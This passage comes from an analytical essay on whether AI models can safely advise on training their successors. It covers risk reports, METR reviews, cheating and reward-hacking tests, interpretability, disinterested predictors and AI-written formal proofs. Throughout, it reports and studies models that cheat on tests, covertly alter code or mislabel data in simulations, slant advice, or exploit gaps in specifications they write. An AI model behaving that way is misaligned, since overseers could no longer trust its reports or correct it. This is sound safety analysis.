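Those estimates all assume that the models aren't good at acting covertly, which is the first of Anthropic's eight claims. If they are better at it than the company thinks, its tests are more likely to have missed something and its safeguards are less likely to work. If that one mistake raised the chance of pervasive misalignment to 5% and the unstopped share to 90%, the risk would be 4.5 units, nine times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first did, and the first limitation it lists is that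 models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

Context-dependent misalignment is the most worrying type for an adviser. A model would have it if it behaved well on everything except decisions about its own successors, or behaved well only while it thought it was being tested. Anthropic rates the expected harm from this type as "low", but is less confident about this than about ruling out pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz thinks the argument for this rating amounts to little more than the company's past experience. He also doubts that misalignment is much less dangerous when it is confined to particular situations, since those might include situations where the model has a lot to gain.

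Mowshowitz's criticism of the eight pathways resembles the problem with planting flawed proposals to test reviewers. Anthropic argues that it has dealt with each pathway and that the list represents the whole threat well enough. Mowshowitz objects that by preparing for these eight, Anthropic has made them unrepresentative of the dangers it hasn't thought of. He would find the argument more convincing if the eight had served as a surprise test.

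Anthropic also asked Claude to review the risk assessment, and printed the review in the report. This is a fairly pure case of contained advice, since a model criticised a document about models like itself while people kept the decision. According to Mowshowitz, who shares the concern, Claude warned that a developer who knows how it will measure alignment may end up training models to do well on the measurements. Anthropic had considered the problem and thought it minor. The advice seems sensible, but Anthropic gave up little by printing it. A case in which such a review had changed a rating would be more informative.

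The most capable model in the August report is Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal work. It scored 62.8% on the company's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. METR was somewhat reassured by weeks of public use of Opus 4.6, but nobody outside Anthropic will get that kind of experience with Model 2. So the model that could help most as a research adviser also has a shorter and more private record.

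### Why METR agreed

On 20 October, METR published its review of the August assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

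They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This makes the rating weaker evidence that the risk isn't higher, though there may be other reasons to think so.

The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public report would therefore probably be too confident in the monitoring.

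A model's limited capability is a better reason to trust its containment than to trust its advice. To cause a catastrophe by itself, a model would have to carry out a long, complicated plan without anyone noticing. An adviser with a bad recommendation only has to be convincing, because the staff carry out the plan. Limited capability still gives some protection, since it is also hard to keep up a consistent bias over months of research without contradicting itself or leaving traces in its working. But slanting a single answer to the question about the successor would take much less skill.

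It is also a reason that won't hold for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out two weeks later and drew on much deeper access to the company. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning for automated research. By 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A company that relies on its model being too weak to do serious harm needs to know when this stops being true, and it will be less and less able to tell.

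Carlsmith's sweet spot requires a model that is good enough at research to help but still too weak to take over. The case for the advisory strategy is strongest if a model can be excellent at designing experiments while remaining poor at covert action. Anthropic's August argument relies on something like this gap. METR's reviews are compatible with it, but they don't show how long it will last.

### What tests for misbehaviour can show

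Other evidence comes from watching what models do when they could cheat, for example on coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly. An average cheating rate can hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose a developer runs a model equally often in 20 scenarios and catches it cheating in 1% of all runs. The model might have cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 19, or in 1% of runs in every scenario. In the first case, it might be excellent in most jobs and dangerous in one. The company would learn more from the rate in the scenario that most resembles research on a successor than from the average.

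When a task ends in a test, an agent can cheat by passing the test without doing the work. A question such as "is this evidence good enough?" has no test, and the nearest equivalent of cheating is an answer that reads well but leaves out the difficult part. An agent that never cheated on tasks with a test might still write answers like that. The two behaviors are probably related, so a model that rarely cheats is probably the better choice of adviser, but it would take a separate study to find out how strong the connection is.

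A model that fails its developer's alignment tests could still be useful under tight restrictions, and the advisory strategy is designed for roughly this kind of model. A company might reasonably consult such a model about a bug in its training code but ignore its opinion on whether to train a successor.

Passing such tests can be weaker evidence of alignment if the developer retrains the models that fail. Suppose there are 100 candidate models, half of them seriously misaligned, and that every good model passes the tests while 80% of the misaligned ones fail. Sixty models pass, of which ten, or about 17%, are misaligned. If the developer then retrains the 40 that failed until they pass, and this fixes the misalignment in half of them but only hides it in the rest, all 100 models pass and 30 are misaligned. Retraining has reduced the number of misaligned models from 50 to 30, but a model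 that passes is now more likely to be misaligned.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the same complaint about alignment benchmarks in general. She writes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game them, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Anthropic found a small example in February while training Mythos Preview. A reward intended to encourage honesty was teaching the model to pile on disclaimers and caveats, so the company went back three days to an earlier version and changed the training. An adviser with that habit would seem scrupulous to a reviewer but tell them very little.

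Defects in training seem to cause much of the trouble. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model was more willing to do serious harm to complete a task than it had been before this training, and more willing than several models the company has released. When Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. Developers can therefore do something about this kind of misalignment, and a company could reasonably ask about such defects in an adviser's training before relying on it. Anthropic adds that cheating in training isn't the only cause.

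Researchers have also looked for behaviour closer to biased research. On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped with fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. If an adviser mislabelled the data behind a safety assessment, everyone who later used it could work carefully and still get the wrong answer. These case studies used artificial, high-stakes settings, so they show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

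### Looking inside the model

All of these measurements assess behaviour, and a scheming model that behaved well would do well on most of them. Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by examining what happens inside a model while it works. If researchers could see why a model recommended a training method, they would depend much less on how it behaves in tests.

They probably can't do that yet. Anthropic's August definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes, refers to a person who fully understands what a model is doing, perhaps through powerful interpretability tools that "may not currently exist". When Anthropic investigated the summer's security incidents, it used some existing interpretability methods to inspect the models' internal states, partly to find out how far the models had realised that they were on the real internet.

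A tool can be useful without giving a full explanation. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser is scheming, and has a tool that raises an alarm for 70% of schemers and 5% of honest models. If the tool raises no alarm, the chance of scheming falls to about 3.4%. If it raises one, the chance rises to about 61%, and the company would have a very good reason to stop asking that model for advice. An alarm is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one. If the tool always misses the same schemers, running it a hundred more times wouldn't reduce the 3.4% much.

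The 70% is the hard number to estimate, because researchers need examples of schemers, and the ones they build on purpose may differ from one that arises by accident. Interpretability would also help much less with honest mistakes, because it is more likely to reveal that a model is hiding something than that it has overlooked something.

### An adviser with no stake in the answer

Building an adviser that has no motives might avoid the difficulty of checking them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and isn't trying to achieve anything by answering. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, works with several of his co-authors at LawZero. They would prefer an adviser without goals, whereas Davidad hopes that models will turn out to have good ones.

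Older proposals for AI "oracles" mostly focused on how to keep a finished superintelligence in a box. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train the AI inside the box, in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences.

They call a predictor *honest* if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that its answers depend only on its starting assumptions, its design and its data, and never on what those answers might cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong. They call a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in which outcomes follow from its predictions. It may still predict those outcomes, including the effects of its own answer, just as a meteorologist can forecast that a storm warning will empty the beaches without caring whether it does.

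The target for an honest answer comes from Bayes' rule. Write P₀ for the starting assumptions, D for the training data, and P for the beliefs that result from updating P₀ on D. Asked about a statement y in a context x, the predictor Q should give

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x).

The first step in building such a system is to prepare the data. Most text records what somebody said, so a model that learns to continue text learns to say what people say. Bengio and colleagues would label nearly all text as claims, for example "the company asserted on this date that its training method was safe". They would reserve plain factual statements for things like measurements, completed computations and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate.

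For instance, suppose half of all training methods are safe, and companies announce that a method is safe 90% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. They will make the announcement for 75% of methods, so a model that imitates them will say "safe" 75% of the time. A predictor that treats the announcement as evidence would reason that the chance of safety, given the announcement, is

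(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

If the company made no announcement, the same reasoning gives 20%. A company asking about its own method would presumably prefer the 60%, or at least should.

The second step is the training. Developers usually reward a model for results or for answers that people like, and Bengio and colleagues think this is how models acquire unintended goals. Their predictor learns only to explain a fixed collection of data, and nothing in its training depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. They call this property consequence-invariance. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, and the predictor estimates whether each is true. People can read these statements along with the answer.

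Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before anyone sees it. It uses the predictor itself to estimate the probability of specified harms if the system answers and if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, such as the equivalent of multiplying the odds by 1.5. With that limit, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, which about doubles the odds. It would allow one that raised the risk from 20% to 25%, because that multiplies the odds by only 1.33, even though the increase in percentage points is five times as large. A company using this for decisions that were already dangerous would want a stricter limit, or an absolute limit as well.

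### What the proof establishes

Under the paper's assumptions, the main result puts a small upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if it would cause harm above a chosen threshold even with the guardrail in place.

Intuitively, a predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a harmful plan gets through only if the predictor underestimates the danger on ten separate questions. If it has a 10% chance of doing so by accident on each question, and the accidents are independent, the chance of all ten is one in ten billion. A scheming predictor would get all ten wrong on purpose, but nothing in training rewards this, so training isn't directed toward the very few predictors that behave this way. Training for accuracy also penalizes coordinated deception, because every false answer moves the predictor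 further from the training target.

The bound depends mostly on the assumption that mistakes don't share a cause that training favours. Suppose the predictor gives slightly too much weight to what companies publish about their own models. It could then underestimate the danger on all ten questions for that one reason, and the chance of ten mistakes might be 10% instead of one in ten billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that any link between what training favours and what is dangerous would be accidental, and they give a more detailed version in an appendix. But nobody has yet carried out this training on a powerful system.

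The guarantee also requires that nobody has tampered with the selection of the data and that the step that labels text as claims or facts works. The paper specifies what this step must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. Safety is relative to P, the beliefs that the data justify, rather than to the truth, so even a perfect predictor would miss a new danger if the data contained no sign of it. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

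Those exclusions matter a lot for the company's question about its successor. A disinterested predictor wouldn't recommend a training method to pass on its goals, and its training wouldn't have taught it to please the staff. This would prevent scheming and much of the shallow work. The predictor might still be wrong, because there is so little data about models more capable than any that exist. An honest predictor would at least show this by giving answers close to its starting assumptions. An answer of "around 40%, and the evidence hardly changes that" could be quite useful to a committee about to treat ten clean test results as conclusive.

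### From predictions to choices

To help it decide what to do, the company could ask the predictor for the probability of a serious accident within two years if it trains the successor by method A, by method B, or not at all. Say the answers are 8%, 5% and 3%. The predictor hasn't recommended anything, so somebody still has to decide whether reducing the risk from 5% to 3% is worth the delay, and others can see how that person's goals affect the decision. This is much like the arrangement between an adviser and the people who decide, except that the predictor does even less than the adviser.

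Keeping goals out of the system gets harder once people also want it to come up with the options. Bengio and colleagues would put any goal-directed part in separate code that people can read and inspect, and that code would call on the predictor and have to pass its guardrail. They acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

A search can do damage even if its goal is exactly right and nobody has lied. Suppose a program considers 1,000 training plans, each of which carries a 10% risk, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by two percentage points in either direction. The program picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which will be around 3.5%. The company thinks this plan has about a third of the usual risk, but it has the same 10% risk as the others and was picked because the predictor underestimated its risk the most. If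 the program had compared only three plans, the lowest estimate would have been about 8.3%. Running the same predictor again would repeat the mistake, so the company would need other evidence about the chosen plan, or a much shorter list.

Some predictions also change what they predict. Suppose the company asks whether its rivals would join a pause. If the answer is "probably not", it won't propose one, and the rivals won't pause. If the answer is "probably", it proposes one and most of them agree. Either answer would turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one an honest predictor should give. A disinterested predictor wouldn't choose between them to get its way, but its answer would still determine whether the rivals pause. The company can partly avoid this problem by asking a conditional question, such as how likely the rivals are to join if it proposes a pause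 next month.

Evidence that a predictor is disinterested would come mainly from its training. An auditor would ask what data it was trained on and whether any reward depended on the consequences of its answers. In principle, those questions are easier to answer than inferring motives from good behaviour, but developers don't always know what they have trained on. Before it overhauled its training environments in the spring, Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid. A predictor with one fixed dataset and no rewards might be simpler to audit. But it would lack the reward-based training used for today's agents, and Bengio and colleagues treat whether it could compete with those agents as a separate question.

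## How much high-stakes work can be specified and proved

A company that can't fully trust its adviser or its reviewers has good reason to replace advice with proofs wherever it can. Until recently, proofs took too much work for almost all real projects. AI has largely solved that problem for software, but much of the decision about the successor depends on claims that no one has ever stated in a form that could be proved.

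### 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs.

Few open-source developers have written an exact statement of what their library should do, so the researchers reused tests that already existed. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library random data to see whether it crashes. It can only ever try some of the possible inputs. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned each test into a theorem about all of them:

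1. The library and its test become a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with added checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the claim that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for formal proofs, and Rocq's trusted checker accepts or rejects it.
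4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and has to prove the claim for the repaired version.

Claude could have used repairs to cheat, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised repairs, gave Claude credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and audited every repair.

Claude proved the claim for 239 tests and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines. The checker verifies the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

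The no-crash guarantee covers inputs under 64 MB, in programs that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bug, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes. Anthropic also published specifications for some programs that Claude couldn't prove, so the count of 123 successes doesn't give a success rate.

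Lim and colleagues' more basic objection is that a fuzz test usually uses a library in only one way. Their example is a library that reads data in pieces. Suppose there are 64 bytes and a program asks for 40, then for another 40. Only 24 are left, but the faulty library copies 40 anyway and takes the last 16 from memory it shouldn't touch. The fuzz test reads only once, so Claude could correctly prove that the test never crashes, but any program that read twice would still hit the bug.

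Lim and colleagues propose tests that cover every permitted way of using a library, and have built them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these tests are harder because they have to cover sequences of any length, so the researchers have published the tests as a challenge for others.

### The price of a proof

The usual benchmark for the effort of formal verification is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). It took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the size as 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof.

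Anthropic's project took a few weeks. If all fifteen people who signed the announcement had worked on it full time for six weeks, the total would be less than two person-years. But comparing that with the effort spent on seL4 overstates the AI's advantage. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger claim than that it never crashes. Anthropic's project could also build on models of RISC-V and Linux that Theorem supplied.

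Theorem reported a closer comparison in February 2026. AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on formal logic from Rocq into Lean, a similar language, with verification. This took about two person-days of human effort. Doing it by hand would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years, roughly 350 times as long. That ratio depends on the estimate, and translation is easier than starting from nothing. According to OpenNET, Claude has also proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

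Success rates are available for smaller tasks. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof that it meets the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier job of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author, uses these figures in his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025) to argue for a general way of working in which people write the specification, AI writes the program and the proof, and a checker of about 300 lines accepts or rejects them.

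The Lean figure, at least, looks badly out of date. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, mostly on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

A larger formalization followed in October. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a version that a computer can check, in 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents drew on 715 papers and books. The agents found many small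 errors in these sources, and 34 problems that Axiom thought noteworthy.

Few people expected this, even among those doing similar work. A group at Tsinghua University had spent about seven months using AI to check four of the theorems that lead up to the classification. On 3 September, one of its members said that the full proof was still very far off, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), an article on the Chinese science site 科学网. Axiom announced the full proof less than eight weeks later. If a company bases its plans on what AI can't yet prove, those plans will probably go out of date quickly.

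Mathematics is also close to the best case. The classification puts every finite simple group in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for decades, and they didn't need a model of the physical world to write it.

### What proofs still depend on

A useful guarantee about anything outside mathematics requires a model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what people want, and a proof. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 for the proof, five for the model and five for the specification. If proving becomes 350 times faster, the proof takes about a quarter of a day and the whole project takes just over ten days. People then spend more than 97% of that time on the model and the specification.

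Real projects divide their time differently, but people in the field report the same shift. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company, say the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Ammann's thesis for ARIA makes the corresponding point that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If people don't have to trust the author of a proof, they still have to trust whatever the proof takes for granted.

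AI has made it less work to model things that people designed, such as a processor, whose manual defines what each instruction does. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a processor family that is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. Experts guided frontier models through the work.

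Even these models leave gaps where bugs turn up. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes using Claude to test a program with a Lean proof. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced none of the memory errors the tester looked for, but the tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a similar case, where a bug turned up in a system after a team had verified only parts of it.

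Testing is still worthwhile after a proof. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker that its developers had proved correct. They still tested it on about 64 million deliberately altered certificates, and it never crashed or hung. The same test found at least five bugs in a rival checker. According to the paper, testing adds nothing to a proof but can check its assumptions, such as that a real compiler behaves like its mathematical model.

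There is no authoritative description of how training shapes an AI's goals. An AI could draft a mathematical model of the process in an afternoon, but even if proofs were easy to produce, only experiments could show whether the model was right, and the most informative experiment would be to train the successor.

Stating what is wanted has probably changed the least. Suppose the company wants to keep its test questions out of the successor's training data, and specifies a filter that must remove every document containing one. A filter that deletes everything meets this specification, so the company adds that the filter must keep all other documents. A capable AI can then write the filter and prove that it meets the specification, but a document that paraphrases a test question will still get through.

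Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions of this kind in their own benchmark, even though they had checked the specifications carefully. Many of the rules people care about aren't written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules, which automated tools rarely detect because the program doesn't crash. The 123-library project avoided this problem by relying on what developers had already written into their tests. Every program had to run without crashing, and many tests also checked something more specific, such as whether data is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed.

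### Sorting the successor decision

"Should we train the successor?" contains many smaller questions, and some of them do have proofs.

| Part of the decision | What could settle it | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data program leave the original files unchanged? | Proof | Whether they are the right files |
| Does the filter remove every exact copy of a test question? | Proof | Paraphrases |
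| Can a training run start without approval from two named people? | Proof | Whether they read what they approved |
| Can the present model alter its own test records? | Proof, given a model of the computers involved | Anything that model leaves out, such as a person who alters them |
| How often do small trial versions of the successor cheat? | Measurement | Whether the full-sized version will behave the same way |
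| How many planted flaws do reviewers catch? | Measurement | Flaws that nobody thought to plant |
| Do the tests cover the situations that matter? | Judgement | Situations nobody has imagined |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Judgement | Whether the people who share the risk would agree |
| Should the company go ahead? | Judgement | Whether waiting would have been better |

The provable items are nearly all about software, but they are worth proving because the company could then stop worrying about a whole class of accidents and tampering, and its staff would have more time for the questions lower down. Ammann points out that someone who didn't carry out a verification also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. For example, a regulator with a flawless proof about the company's training software would still have to find out whether the company had used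 that software.

A single claim can combine all three kinds of question. Take the earlier example of an adviser that the company consults on 20 irreversible decisions. If at most one answer in 200 is harmful, and reviewers miss at most 10% of the harmful ones, then the probability that any harmful answer gets through is at most

20 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

A proof can settle whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the figures of one in 200 and 10% have to be measured, probably on questions unlike the 20 that matter. If the adviser gives harmful answers to one in 20 of those, the bound rises from 1% to 10%, even though the original proof is still valid. People also have to judge whether 1% would be acceptable.

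A safety case for the successor could work much the same way on a larger scale. Ammann's list of things ARIA would eventually like to model formally includes research planning and risk assessment. For scientific models with uncertain causes, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check on a safety case might reveal that one chapter assumes the successor can't influence its own training and another assumes it can. A safety case that could be checked this way would be a real improvement on forty pages of prose, though it could be consistent and still be wrong.

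Tegmark proposes that people use their most powerful neural networks to write verified programs that do the work, instead of deploying the networks themselves. He says that if a brilliant researcher invented a new way to steer a rocket, people would ask for the method as code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls. He conjectures that more capable networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into such code.

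The company could follow this advice with its present model and might get a lot of useful software. The approach would work well for rockets, because physicists can say precisely how a rocket moves and where it should go. But the company wants a successor largely for research and advice, and nobody has a specification of good research. If Tegmark's conjecture is right, verified programs will be able to do more jobs, but people would still have to decide which of the remaining jobs to give to a neural network.

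### When AI writes the specification

To some extent, AI already writes the specifications too. Lim and colleagues had one agent work out the rules for using each library from its code and documentation, while others turned the rules into tests and formal logic. People then checked the results by hand. Tolmach and Klaus describe a looser example, in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but add that this doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a proof is only about the description of the code it uses.

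An AI can get the specification wrong, and the checker won't detect the error. When Bursuc and colleagues had models translate specifications from one language to another, some translations lost part of the meaning, which led to some of the trivial solutions they found. These errors were presumably accidental, but a scheming AI that wrote both the specification and the program could leave a gap in the specification and exploit it in the program. The proof that the two agree would still be valid. Staff would have to spot the gap themselves, as with the hospital missing from the grid's specification.

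A draft specification is easier to judge than most advice. It may fill a few pages when the proof fills thousands, and people can reuse it once they have examined it carefully. They can also have two different models draft it independently, then use software to look for a case that one draft allows and the other forbids. Judging such a case, such as whether a filter should keep a particular document, is much easier than judging whether a page of logic is complete. This comparison won't reveal anything that both models overlooked.

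Sometimes a specification can also be compared with something real. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that on more than 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter gave the same result as the standard version of Python 99.95% of the time. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases, and they could be counted only because there was a standard version to compare with.

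The company has no standard definition of a safe successor. Suppose its adviser proposes to call the successor "safe to rely on" if it causes no serious incident in 10,000 simulated tasks. The definition is clear, and software can test whether the successor meets it. But somebody chose what counts as serious, which tasks to simulate and how many are enough, and each choice could reasonably have gone another way. The analysts in the farm study mostly left such choices to their agent. Staff who adopt the adviser's definition may be letting the adviser decide in advance whether the successor counts as safe.

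Ammann treats some of these choices as political, because a specification sets how much risk is acceptable for people who had no part in writing it. ARIA has funded research into how the people affected could deliberate over these choices. The company could start with something smaller. Its staff could write their own definition of "safe to rely on" before reading the adviser's, then ask the adviser to find cases where the two definitions give different answers.
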